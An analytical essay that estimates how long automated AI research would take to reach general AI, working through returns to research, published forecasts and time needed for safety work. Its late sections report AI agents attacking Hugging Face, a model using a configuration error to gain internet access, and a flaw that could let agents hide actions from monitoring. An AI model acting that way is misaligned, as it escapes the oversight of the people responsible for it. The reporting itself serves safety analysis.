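Forethought assumes in its equations that a 1% increase in AI labour always raises research input by 0.5%. If labour can't fully replace experiments, that percentage falls as labour becomes abundant, and r falls in proportion. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.83 and equal weights on labour and compute, ASARA would speed up software progress 7.5-fold. Labour would then be so plentiful that another 1% would raise research input by only about 0.25%, half as much as Forethought assumes, so an r of 1.2 would drop to 0.6 as soon as ASARA started work.

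Anyone who lowers the initial speed-up from 15 to 8 because compute is scarce should therefore also lower r. Combining a speed-up of 8 with an r of 1.2 would account for the shortage only at the start of the period.

### How much room software has to improve

Returns should also fall as software approaches the limit of what any algorithm could achieve. Forethought estimates that this limit is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude beyond the training efficiency of ASARA. A system trained at that limit would be as capable as one trained today with at least a million times as much compute.

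The first of the estimate's two parts compares how efficiently ASARA and people learn. A person's brain does the equivalent of about 10^24 calculations while learning over a lifetime. If training ASARA takes 10^28, people learn about 10,000 times as efficiently, or four factors of ten. Forethought widens this to a range of two to six factors of ten.

The second part is how far human learning falls short of the limit. Forethought multiplies several possible gains:

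| Possible improvement on human learning | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Far more data for a brain of this size | 10× to 100,000× |
| Only data relevant to the job | 3× to 10× |
| Better-quality data | 3× to 300× |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3× to 100× |
| Combining the traits of the ablest people | 3× to 10× |
| A fundamentally better learning algorithm | 3× to 30× |
| Better coordination between copies | 3× to 10× |

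Multiplying the gains gives about 4 factors of ten at the low end and 14 at the high end. Forethought lowers the upper figure to 10 because 14 seems extremely high and some of the gains may overlap.

These numbers are guesses about technology that nobody has built, and Forethought considers this parameter especially uncertain. The largest recorded gain in training efficiency it found was 100-fold over three years, for GPT-2. More recently, Cunningham and colleagues reported a 700-fold gain at the same level of performance from 2019 to 2026. Both are well short of a millionfold. Large gains in software are clearly possible but not guaranteed. Eth and Davidson cite a study of algorithms in general, in which nearly half of the classes examined had barely become more efficient over several decades, at least on large problems.

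The limit matters little for a science-first period, because general AI is probably much closer. In Forethought's model, r falls by the same amount with each doubling until it reaches zero at the limit. If r starts at 1.2 and the limit is 11 factors of ten away, r drops to 1 after slightly less than two factors of ten. Forethought counts a factor of ten as one year of AI progress at the recent pace, so if general AI is two years of such progress away, it would arrive at about the point where r reaches 1.

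At these values, the pace of software progress would peak only about a quarter above its starting level. By the time AI progress had covered the two-year distance, the pace would be close to its starting level if the limit were 6 factors of ten away, and about a third above it if the limit were 16 factors of ten away. Holding the initial speed-up constant would therefore approximate Forethought's median case well, but it would be a poor approximation if r were 0.4 or 3.6.

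### A test that uses today's AI systems

Forethought's method starts with a company that has already automated its research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback loop is already strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

**return to research × research effort per ECI point × ECI points per unit of algorithmic progress > 1**

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, which includes experiments as well as human and AI labour. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year, which gives a return of 1.

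The last quantity comes from comparing models' ECI scores with the compute used to train them. Scores rise by about 4.5 points each time compute doubles, or about 6.5 points each time it grows by a factor of e (about 2.72). Cunningham and colleagues assume that better algorithms raise scores in the same way as more compute.

Nobody has measured the middle quantity, so they work out how large it must be for the product to exceed 1. With the other two at 1 and 6.5, an extra ECI point must raise research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research more than about 15% more productive.

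Cunningham and colleagues then compare recent experience with this threshold. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 together with Anthropic's coding agent. The researchers assume that AI gave engineers no benefit at that time. By 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. To reach the threshold, productivity would have had to rise nearly 12-fold over the same 16 points.

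#### Problems with the 9% figure

Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation very rough, and its errors go in both directions. The fourfold figure comes from employees' own estimates and is very likely too high. It also describes people's work rather than research as a whole, which depends on experiments too. Both problems suggest that the true figure is below 9%. But the engineers' survey was about Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are for Claude Opus 4.8, so the uplift and the points don't match if the two models have different scores.

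The 9% is also an average over more than a year, during which AI became more useful for research. If the uplift rose from nothing to 1.5-fold over the first eight points and from 1.5-fold to fourfold over the next eight, each point would have added about 5% at first and about 13% more recently. The more recent figure is close to the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point is probably increasing, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

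Anthropic's later staff polls, which averaged an uplift of about 12-fold, don't show that the company has crossed the threshold. The polls are very weak evidence. The model they cover also probably has a higher ECI score than Claude Opus 4.8, and the uplift needed to cross the threshold grows with each ECI point.

Even a perfect measurement of the uplift might not settle the matter, because the 15% threshold depends on the assumption that algorithmic efficiency triples every year. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates from 1.5-fold a year for pretraining at small scale to tenfold for the whole training process. The next table shows how the threshold changes if research effort still triples each year:

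| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Threshold per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.37 | 42% |
| 3-fold | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

At the tenfold rate, a 9% gain per point would already be enough. But research effort may have been growing faster than threefold by then. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Faster growth in effort lowers the return to research and raises the threshold again. So we can't tell from the published data which side of the threshold AI companies are on, though Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion that the loop was still too weak is the more natural reading.

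The two approaches are more consistent than their different methods might suggest. If ECI scores rise by 4.5 points per doubling of algorithmic efficiency, Cunningham and colleagues' threshold of 15% per point means that research effort has to double each time efficiency does. Forethought treats a doubling of training efficiency as equivalent to quadrupling AI labour, which after full automation would double research input if compute stayed fixed. Full automation would therefore bring the loop almost exactly to the threshold. Forethought's r of 1.2 is slightly above it, mainly because Forethought assumes a better return to research.

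### Feedback through chips and revenue

The argument so far assumes a fixed supply of chips. But better AI could help design chips, and its revenue could pay for more of them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a model in which discoveries in one field help research in others and higher economic output pays for further research. In this model, growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

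Two feedback loops can speed up growth together even if neither could alone. Suppose that doubling the quality of software multiplies the yearly improvement in software by 2^0.8, or 1.74. Software then improves by more each year, but not by twice as much, so its percentage growth rate falls. Suppose also that doubling the quality of chips multiplies the yearly improvement in software by 2^0.3, or 1.23, and that software and chips affect progress in chips in the same way. If both double in quality, each improves 1.74 × 1.23 = 2.14 times as fast as before, which is more than double, so both growth rates rise. As Cunningham and colleagues restate the general condition, growth rates rise if the largest eigenvalue of a matrix of these exponents exceeds 1. In this example, it is 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1.

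Davidson and colleagues calibrated a simple simulation to trends in AI progress. When software research was fully automated in the simulation, along with 5% of the work in other sectors, it reached a singularity within six years. They found that bottlenecks don't overturn this result if AI takes over further tasks fast enough.

The six years run until output in the model becomes infinite. General AI would presumably arrive earlier, so the figure is not an estimate of the science-first period. The calibration also assumes that AI has fully automated software research.

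Forethought considers the hardware feedback loops more likely than the software loop to sustain acceleration. It puts the chance at about 65% for chip technology and about 80% for chip production, each acting by itself. But companies have to build factories and data centres before these loops have much effect, so over a year or two they would probably add little to the growth in chip supply already under way.

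Economic feedback matters more if the software loop fades. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a weaker form of it is already at work, since AI companies use revenue from better models to buy more chips. If automated research slowed down halfway to general AI, extra chips could still drive the remaining progress.

### The case for an early fade

The history of other industries supports the sceptics' view. Cunningham and colleagues note that in fields from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required more and more research. AI research would be unusual because its own results would supply the extra researchers, but those researchers would have to keep finding useful things to do.

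An experiment by METR suggests that current AI systems soon stop finding improvements. It had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, and compared their costs with those of human contributors, who needed roughly $2,500 of labour for each 1% improvement. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the agents found their first improvements cheaply but had almost stopped making progress once a run had cost a few thousand dollars, so more copies of such agents would add little. However, the agents' results come from a single run, and an AI system that could replace every human researcher would presumably keep making progress wherever people still can.

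AI systems have also been getting better at choosing what to work on. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the company's 2025 models. If this trend continues, agents may plateau later.

The writer Ramez Naam argued in September 2026 that the feedback loop was 5 to 10 times too weak for an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues found a much smaller shortfall, since their 9% is more than half of the 15% required. If Naam's shortfall meant an r of 0.1 to 0.2 after full automation, each doubling of software would take between 2.3 and 6.5 times as long as the last, and even a large initial speed-up would disappear after a few doublings. But measurements taken while people still do much of the research understate how strong the loop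 will be once people are no longer needed, partly because AI systems now spend so much time waiting for human input.

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett are also sceptical. According to Forethought, they doubt that a software-driven intelligence explosion would last for more than one factor of ten of algorithmic progress. Forethought expects at least several.

This disagreement matters for a science-first period if general AI is about two factors of ten away. On Erdil and Barnett's view, automated researchers would cover up to half the distance quickly and then slow down. The rest would have to come from more chips or much slower software progress, so most of the period would pass after the initial burst.

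## Turning the estimates into a length in months or years

If general AI is three years of progress away when AI systems take over AI research, and software then improves eight times as fast as before, the science-first period lasts about nine months. Plausible changes to the inputs give lengths from a few weeks to several years. The calculation leaves out training runs, safety tests and deliberate pauses, which could lengthen a short period considerably.

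Three years is longer than the two implied by Kokotajlo and Lifland's guess about breadth, but it makes the comparison easier because Forethought reports its results for three years of progress. For a sense of scale, OpenAI took about three years to get from GPT-2 to ChatGPT, and another three to get to o3, one of its early reasoning models.

### The length at a constant pace

The simplest version of the estimate keeps the developer's chips fixed and the pace constant. With Forethought's assumption that software supplied half of recent AI progress, three years of AI progress on fixed chips requires six years of software progress at the old rate. Software that improves eight times as fast gets there in three-quarters of a year. In general:

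**length in months = 24 × distance ÷ speed-up**

The distance is measured in years of AI progress at the recent pace, and the speed-up applies only to software. The table covers Forethought's range of speed-ups.

| Distance | Speed-up of 2 | Speed-up of 8 | Speed-up of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 12 months | 3 months | 3 weeks |
| 3 years | 36 months | 9 months | 2 months |
| 10 years | 120 months | 30 months | 7.5 months |

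A speed-up of 2 only makes up for the frozen chips, so AI progress as a whole runs at its old pace and the period lasts exactly as long as the distance. With the two-year distance, the period lasts six months at a speed-up of 8 and a year at a speed-up of 4. A speed-up of 4 fits the evidence about as well as 8.

The 24 in the formula depends on software's share of recent progress. If software supplied two-thirds of it, the 24 becomes 18 and the period shrinks from nine months to just under seven. If software supplied a third, the 24 becomes 36 and the period lasts more than thirteen months.

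Companies would probably keep buying chips. Forethought calls its assumption of fixed compute conservative, and one variant of its model has compute growing about 4,000-fold over five years. If extra chips keep adding half a year of AI progress every year, as they have been, the 36-month period shortens to 24 months and the nine-month period to eight. The nine-month period changes less because software is already improving very fast in that case.

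### When the pace changes

If the pace changes, the length also depends on r, the returns to software research. Forethought assumes that software doubles every three months before automation, so six years of software progress is 24 doublings. With an eightfold speed-up, the first doubling takes about 11 days. If r is 1, the other 23 take the same time each, for a total of nine months.

If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 9% longer than the one before. The last takes nearly three months, about as long as a doubling took before automation, and the whole period lasts 30 months. If r is 2, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and the period lasts three and a half months.

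The table uses a distance of three years, an initial speed-up of 8, and Forethought's median of 0.3 for p, which determines how quickly the pace changes. The last column adds the half-year of progress that chips have been contributing each year. It leaves out the extra experiments those chips would allow, so its longer figures may be overestimates.

| r | Length with fixed chips | Length with chips growing as before |
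|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 150 years | 3 years |
| 0.7 | 30 months | 17 months |
| 1 | 9 months | 8 months |
| 1.2 | 6 months | 6 months |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 3.4 months |

The 150-year figure means that automated research on fixed chips would nearly stop before it reached general AI, and the world would have to wait for more chips. It isn't a forecast, because the supply of chips is growing. At the recent rate, that growth would cover the three-year distance in six years, even without software progress. If the speed-up fades, the length of the period therefore depends mostly on how fast companies can build data centres.

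The table also leaves out the fall in r as software approaches its limit. If r starts at 1.2 and the limit is 11 factors of ten away, the period lasts about seven months instead of six. If the limit is only 6 factors of ten away, it lasts about nine months, the same as at a constant pace.

#### Which input matters most

The next table starts from the six-month case (a distance of three years, a speed-up of 8, an r of 1.2, fixed chips and no limit on software) and changes one input at a time. The range for distance comes from the earlier calculation based on Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% interval, and the other ranges come from Forethought.

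| Input | Range | Length of the period |
|---|---|---|
| r | 0.4 to 3.6 | 150 years to 2.6 months |
| Initial speed-up | 2 to 32 | 25 months to 7 weeks |
| Distance | 0.5 to 5.9 years | 1.4 to 8.9 months |
| p | 0.15 to 0.6 | 7.4 to 4.5 months |

The returns to software research, r, affect the estimated length most, but nearly all of that effect comes from low values of r. Raising r from 1.2 to 3.6 shortens the period by less than four months, while lowering it to 0.4 adds more than a century if the supply of chips is fixed. For someone confident that r is at least 1, the initial speed-up matters most.

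The distance has less effect here because progress speeds up, so the later years of the distance take less time to cover than the early ones. If r is below 1, the later years take longer, and both the distance and p matter more. With r at 0.7 and chips fixed, raising p from 0.15 to 0.6 lengthens the period from 16 months to more than 11 years.

r and the speed-up are also connected, because a shortage of experiments lowers both, and changing one input at a time ignores this. Someone who thinks scarce compute will hold research back might choose a speed-up of 4 and an r of 0.7. These values give a period of five years if the supply of chips stays fixed, or about two years if it keeps growing.

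### Delays that the models leave out

At an r of 2, the last of the 24 doublings would take about a day. A developer would struggle to train a new model in a day, let alone test it. Forethought also assumes that people never delay the work to understand what the systems have found, check that the systems are safe or assess the legal risk.

#### Training runs

A better algorithm improves the automated researchers only after the developer has used it to train their successors. Forethought says it allowed for training time when it estimated the initial speed-up.

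Forethought's variant with shorter training runs assumes that training gets faster in step with research. Suppose instead that new models arrive on a fixed schedule. Between arrivals, the researchers keep finding improvements, but they don't get any better or more numerous themselves, while the remaining ideas get harder. With Forethought's median values and fixed chips, the 24 doublings then take:

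- 6 months if every improvement helps the researchers at once
- 11 months if a new model arrives every three months
- 14 months if a new model arrives every six months

If general AI exists only once a model built with the final software is ready, the last two figures round up to 12 and 18 months.

These longer figures are probably too high. They count some of the training time twice, since the initial speed-up already accounts for it, and some improvements would help before the next model was ready. For example, a program that runs the current model with less compute gives the developer more automated researchers the same day. But the calculation shows that a delay of a few months can double the length of a short period.

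Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a general limit of this kind. In his model, an improvement in AI's research ability raises the pace of research only after a delay, which covers everything from evaluating the idea to deploying the new system. The strength of the feedback is a "reproduction number", R, the analogue of the number of people whom one infected person goes on to infect. An R above 1 means that a small gain in ability leads to a larger gain in the next cycle. However much research a developer does in each cycle, the feedback can't make a gain grow faster than:

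**maximum growth rate = ln(R) ÷ delay**

Each cycle can multiply a gain by at most R. More researchers or chips bring the process closer to this limit, but only stronger feedback or a shorter cycle can move it past that limit.

R is the gain that feeds back into research divided by the rate at which research gets harder. Under that definition, R equals r in Forethought's equations. With an r of 1.2 and a delay of half a year, the maximum growth rate is ln(1.2) ÷ 0.5, or about 0.36 a year, so the pace can rise by at most 20% per cycle. The schedule with a new model every six months is consistent with this limit, since each generation completes about 16% more doublings of software than the last. At an r of 2, the pace could at most double every six months.

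The limit applies only to the acceleration. A developer whose software progress became eight times faster on the first day would keep that initial speed-up however long its training runs took. But if a science-first period lasts only one or two cycles, the feedback has little time to build up, and modest differences in r matter less than the table above suggests.

Burtsev chose the half-year delay as a plausible value and didn't measure it. A developer that updated its models every month would have a limit six times as high. He also notes that a process that has just become self-amplifying can look like ordinary acceleration at first, so outsiders who watched only the pace of progress might miss the change.

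#### Testing and monitoring

Tests lengthen the cycle if a developer runs them before letting its automated researchers use a new model. A month of testing would extend a three-month cycle to four months, and the period in the example would then last between 11 and 14 months. Testing can also weaken the feedback in Burtsev's model, where R depends on the share of improvements that survive evaluation, training and deployment. An idea that fails a safety test contributes nothing to the next generation.

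Monitoring slows research less than testing does, at least at today's speeds. In 2026, OpenAI introduced a system that checks its models' activity as they work. The system adds about 20% to the compute used for the inference it monitors, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). On a fixed budget, a developer would have about 17% fewer automated researchers, which would slow software progress by only about 5% if p is 0.3.

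Waiting for human judgement could cause longer delays. When OpenAI's monitors report a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and if they can't, they should pause the activity. A system that thinks 30 times as fast as a person could do 15 hours of human thinking in that time. Occasional alarms would hardly matter, but requiring people to approve every experiment would remove much of the gain from automation. Arguably, the developer would then not have automated its research, so the science-first period wouldn't have started.

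#### Deliberate pauses

OpenAI paused some of its most advanced work twice in the second half of 2026. In August, it said it had stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It used the time to strengthen its research environments after its agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face and early evidence had suggested that its next model might have critical cyber abilities. Help Net Security reported that OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold, while smaller training runs continued.

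The next pause came after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access in September. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

The two pauses add up to 25 days, which would lengthen a nine-month science-first period by at most 9%. If software progress were 32 times as fast, the period would last 68 days, and the pauses would lengthen it by at most about 37%. These are upper limits because neither pause stopped all research. The pauses also affected only one company, so a competitor that kept working could have reached general AI on its original schedule.

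Automation might make future pauses shorter than these. OpenAI used teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its restricted environments, and the agents found previously unknown flaws. But finding every flaw takes longer than fixing the known ones. On 22 October, three weeks after training resumed, METR and Redwood Research said that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but that the reviewers hadn't verified the fixes. A developer that waited for outside verification before resuming would need a longer pause.

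### Published forecasts of the length

Published forecasts range from a few months to more than three years, but each measures a different interval. Davidson's 2023 estimate of about three years counts from well before anyone has automated research, and it allows for growth in compute. Compute and algorithms have since improved faster than he expected. The AI Futures Project says that his model originally predicted general AI in 2040, but with newer data it gives median dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

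Kokotajlo and Lifland's takeoff forecast, written in April 2025 for the AI 2027 scenario, assumes that a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and that training compute then stays fixed. Their median dates for the later milestones are July 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher, November 2027 for a superintelligent one, and April 2028 for general superintelligence. On these dates, general superintelligence arrives about a year after the coder and nine months after the superhuman researcher. General AI would come before superintelligence, so a science-first period that starts with the superhuman researcher would last less than nine months. But the uncertainty is huge, with an 80% interval for superintelligence that runs from June 2027 to some time after 2100.

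We can also derive the period's length from their numbers. By the earlier calculation, getting from a superhuman AI researcher to general AI would take about 7.5 years of human-only research. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that such a system makes software progress 25 times as fast as people alone would, which reduces the 7.5 years to less than four months. At Forethought's median speed-up of 8, the same research takes about 11 months.

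Forethought's own forecast uses an amount of progress instead of a final milestone. It ran its model many times with values drawn from its ranges and got these rounded probabilities:

| Amount of AI progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 60% | 40% |
| At least 10 years | 20% | 10% |

If general AI is three years of progress beyond ASARA, the chance that the period lasts less than a year is around 60%. It could be somewhat lower, because the estimate is based on the fastest year after automation, which may not be the first year if research starts slowly and then accelerates.

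The median inputs give a period of only about seven months, but there is also about a 40% chance that three years of progress would never fit into a single year, because many simulations combine a small initial speed-up with low returns. A forecaster who quoted only the median case would mislead readers about how likely a longer period is.

Forethought also tried a version in which AI speeds up research gradually before full automation. The chance of fitting three years of AI progress into one year barely changes, at 59%, but the chance of fitting in ten years of progress rises from 17% to 32%. Forethought attributes this rise to the more favourable values it used for r and for the limit on software progress, so the result doesn't show that a gradual start makes later progress faster.

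#### The AI Futures Project's two forecasts

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced the AI 2027 forecast with a model that gave later dates and a slower transition. The Japanese technology editor 一色 (2026), in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, reports the model's central dates as May 2031 for an Automated Coder and July 2034 for superintelligence, a little over three years later. The science-first period is only part of that interval, which also includes the time before AI can choose research directions as well as people can and the time after general AI arrives.

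With Eli Lifland's inputs, the model gave a 26% chance of getting from an Automated Coder to superintelligence in less than a year and a 43% chance in less than three years. His own probabilities were higher, at 30% and 60%. He raised the three-year figure mainly because the model doesn't include the automation of hardware research, chip production and the wider economy. He also thought that companies with plentiful AI labour could switch to research that needs fewer experiments.

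The model's slower transition comes mostly from a new estimate of how quickly AI systems improve at research taste. In the AI 2027 forecast, each doubling of AI's effect on the pace of research took about 30% less time than the one before. In the new model's median case, if taste were the only thing improving, each doubling would take 20% longer than the one before. Successive doublings got faster in 38% of simulations, and in 17% they sped up at least as much as in AI 2027.

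In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues moved their dates much earlier. They expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development by a substantial amount. They give a 35% to 65% chance that TED-AI, their version of general AI, arrives before 2028. Their main reason was METR's report on Anthropic, from which they calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

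Their summary implies a minimum probability that the period is short, though it doesn't state a length. If TED-AI arrives before 2028 and the superhuman researcher comes first, the two are at most about 14 months apart. So the forecasters give at least a 35% chance to a period shorter than that, and the most bullish of them gives at least 65%. Their actual probabilities could be higher, because a short period could also begin in 2028 or later.

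The reason for an earlier start, rather than the earlier start itself, could make the period shorter. AI that already speeds up research more than expected may also do so after full automation. The December 2025 model included this connection. Among its simulations with a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% sped up more than AI 2027's median case, about twice the share among all simulations.

Kokotajlo wasn't sure the connection was right. He pointed out that if automation came late, companies would have built up a vast stock of chips by then, which could make the transition extremely fast. A late start could therefore come with a short period too.

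Lifland and colleagues kept the structure of their older model and discarded the simulations that didn't match METR's estimate, which gave a median of February 2027 for the superhuman AI researcher. But a model that assigned the evidence such a low probability may be wrong in some way that filtering can't correct. The group's simpler extrapolations give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028, and most of them don't cover what happens after the superhuman researcher arrives.

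The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, considers the update a step in the right direction but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He disagrees more about when the period will start than about how long it will last, since he also expects such a system to lead quickly to general AI or superintelligence.

#### Why the forecasts differ

| Forecast | Start | End | Compute | Length |
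|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 | AI could do 20% of cognitive tasks | AI could do all of them | Growing | About 3 years |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Superintelligence | Fixed | About 1 year |
| Forethought, August 2025 | ASARA | 3 years of AI progress later | Fixed | Under 1 year, with a probability of about 60% |
| AI Futures Project, December 2025 | Automated Coder | Superintelligence | Growing | About 3 years between central dates |
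| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | TED-AI | Growing | Under about 14 months, with a probability of at least 35% to 65% |

The forecasts differ partly because they cover different intervals. Davidson's three years include a long phase of partial automation, and both forecasts that end at superintelligence continue past general AI. If we count only the science-first period, all of these forecasts are compatible with a length of about a year or less.

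But even for nearly the same transition, the AI Futures Project's estimate grew from one year to three between April and December 2025, because the forecasters changed their minds about whether automated research speeds itself up. The newer model also allows for growing compute, which shortens the slowest cases because extra chips keep progress going after software research slows. It therefore gives less weight than AI 2027 did to very fast and very slow outcomes, though it still gives a 38% chance to a transition as fast as AI 2027's median.

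Forethought is between the two. In its median case, progress speeds up only slightly, and it gives a roughly 20% chance that progress will be faster than in Kokotajlo and Lifland's median scenario. These forecasts are less independent than they look, because Lifland and Kokotajlo worked on three of them, and Forethought took some of its evidence on the initial speed-up from AI 2027.

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel forecast when general AI would arrive, but not how long after the automation of AI research. Burtsev cites a median date of 2050 among 205 experts, assuming general AI arrives this century, with the middle half of the answers between 2039 and 2065. These late dates don't necessarily imply a long science-first period. An expert who expects general AI in 2050 might expect AI research to be automated in 2049 or in 2035, which would make the period one year or fifteen.

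Subtracting one group's start date from another group's end date would be a mistake for the same reason. For example, a 23-year period from automated research in 2027 to general AI in 2050 would combine forecasts from people who disagree about how fast AI is improving. Those who expect automated research in 2027 mostly expect general AI soon afterwards, and many who expect general AI in 2050 probably expect automated research much later than 2027. A long science-first period needs its own explanation, such as low returns to software research, a shortage of chips or slow progress on work that is hard to check.

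## How much time safety work needs

A six-month science-first period could give safety researchers as much automated help as a five-year one. If AI makes their experiments 20 times as fast as today, they can do ten years' worth of today's work in six months. At only twice today's speed, the same experiments take five years. But AI can't do much to speed up a parliament, so the shorter period would leave legislators far less time to act on the results.

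How much a long period helps safety also depends on its cause. A shortage of chips would delay general AI, but it would also slow safety experiments. If general AI comes late because AI systems remain poor at work that is slow to check, automated researchers could still run safety experiments very fast, but people would have to do the slow judging. So the benefit depends on how much of the safety work AI can speed up, how much AI labour developers assign to safety, and whether anyone can check the results before general AI arrives.

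### Work at AI speed and work at human speed

Much of safety research is alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. A lot of it is ordinary software work. To stop a model from lying under pressure, for example, researchers have to write training code, collect examples, train the model and test it. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, involves sorting through huge numbers of internal signals to find the few that explain a behaviour. AI systems that could do all of a developer's capability research could presumably do most of this work too, though they would face the same shortage of chips for experiments.

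Other steps depend on how fast people work. A company's board or a regulator has to read the evidence and decide whether it is good enough. Companies that want a common testing standard have to negotiate one, and legislators have to hold hearings and votes. AI could draft all the documents overnight, but people would still have to read them and settle their disagreements. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that passing laws "can take time, and AI is advancing very quickly", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He wants AI companies to set voluntary standards while legislation is under way. Those standards wouldn't have to wait for legislators, but the companies would still need time to negotiate them.

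AI could shorten some of this work. A regulator might read a good summary in an hour instead of spending a week on the full evidence. But if the regulator is deciding whether to trust a company's AI systems, relying on those systems for the summary means partly trusting them already.

Some research is slow because the behaviour under study takes time to appear. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, warn that harder failures may show up only while an AI system works on its own for days. If one such test takes five days, a researcher who learns from each result before designing the next test can fit in about 18 rounds in three months, no matter how fast they think. More chips would only increase the number of tests in each round.

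### A five-year programme done faster

As an illustration, take a safety programme that would occupy people for five years. Four of those years go on experiments, code and analysis, and one goes on judging the evidence and agreeing what to do about it. If AI makes the first part ten times as fast and leaves the second part alone, the programme takes:

**1 + 4 ÷ 10 = 1.4 years**

The programme takes at least a year, however fast the AI becomes. Nobody has measured how much of a real safety programme must run at human speed, so the table also shows a version with only three months of human-speed steps.

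| Speed-up of the other steps | One year at human speed | Three months at human speed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 months | 60 months |
| 2× | 36 months | 32 months |
| 10× | 17 months | 9 months |
| 100× | 12.5 months | 3.6 months |
| Unlimited | 12 months | 3 months |

Once research runs ten times as fast, speeding it up to a hundred times as fast saves about four months, while cutting the human-speed steps from a year to three months saves eight months.

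The programme with a year of human-speed steps can't finish in a nine-month science-first period, however fast the rest of the work goes, unless some of those steps happen beforehand or overlap with other work. For example, a company and a regulator could agree in advance on what evidence would show that a system was safe enough. A committee could also read early results while later experiments run, though it would have to wait for the final result before judging it.

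#### The share of AI labour

The tenfold speed-up also depends on how much AI labour and computing power the developer gives to safety. In Forethought's research model, giving a project five times as much of both makes it only about 2.6 times as fast, because of the penalty for parallel work. If a tenfold speed-up requires 10% of the developer's resources, raising the share to 50% would shorten the programme from 1.4 years to a little under 1.2, and cutting it to 2% would lengthen the programme to about two years. Forethought built the model for capability research, so these figures are only a rough guide to safety research.

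A developer has a reason to keep safety's share of its AI labour low, since labour spent on capabilities improves the product it sells. Outsiders can't easily tell what share safety gets now. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying and addressing AI risks and informing the public about them, but he doesn't say how large.

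### The test of Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) raised the question of whether AI models could help alignment researchers as much as they help the people building the next models. In its experiment, Claude looked for ways to use weak models to supervise the training of stronger ones. In August, Chen and colleagues reported a larger test covering ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with harmful requests disguised by a "jailbreak".

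For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeated the same cycle:

1. Read a survey of the literature and a leaderboard of earlier results.
2. Propose a training method and describe it in a short paper before seeing any result.
3. Send the code to an AI monitor, which rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied a stronger model's behaviour.
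4. Train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
5. Send the model to a separate evaluator and post the score for the other agents to see.

A method's score was the share of the gap to perfect behaviour that it closed. If a model is honest in 40% of cases before training and 85% afterwards, the method has closed three-quarters of the gap. For each failure, Chen and colleagues took the geometric mean of the scores on three to five benchmarks, so a method that left any benchmark unimproved scored zero. They also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

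The agents found methods that worked for all ten failures, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic. For every failure, the top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and they mostly worked in simulated conversations of one to five turns designed to provoke bad behaviour.

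#### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, who had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had each published on at least one of the failures. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so.

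The agents were also cheap. Each cost about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for 6.4 hours cost about $130, not counting the chips for training or the initial literature survey. The study paid researchers $150 an hour, so eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200.

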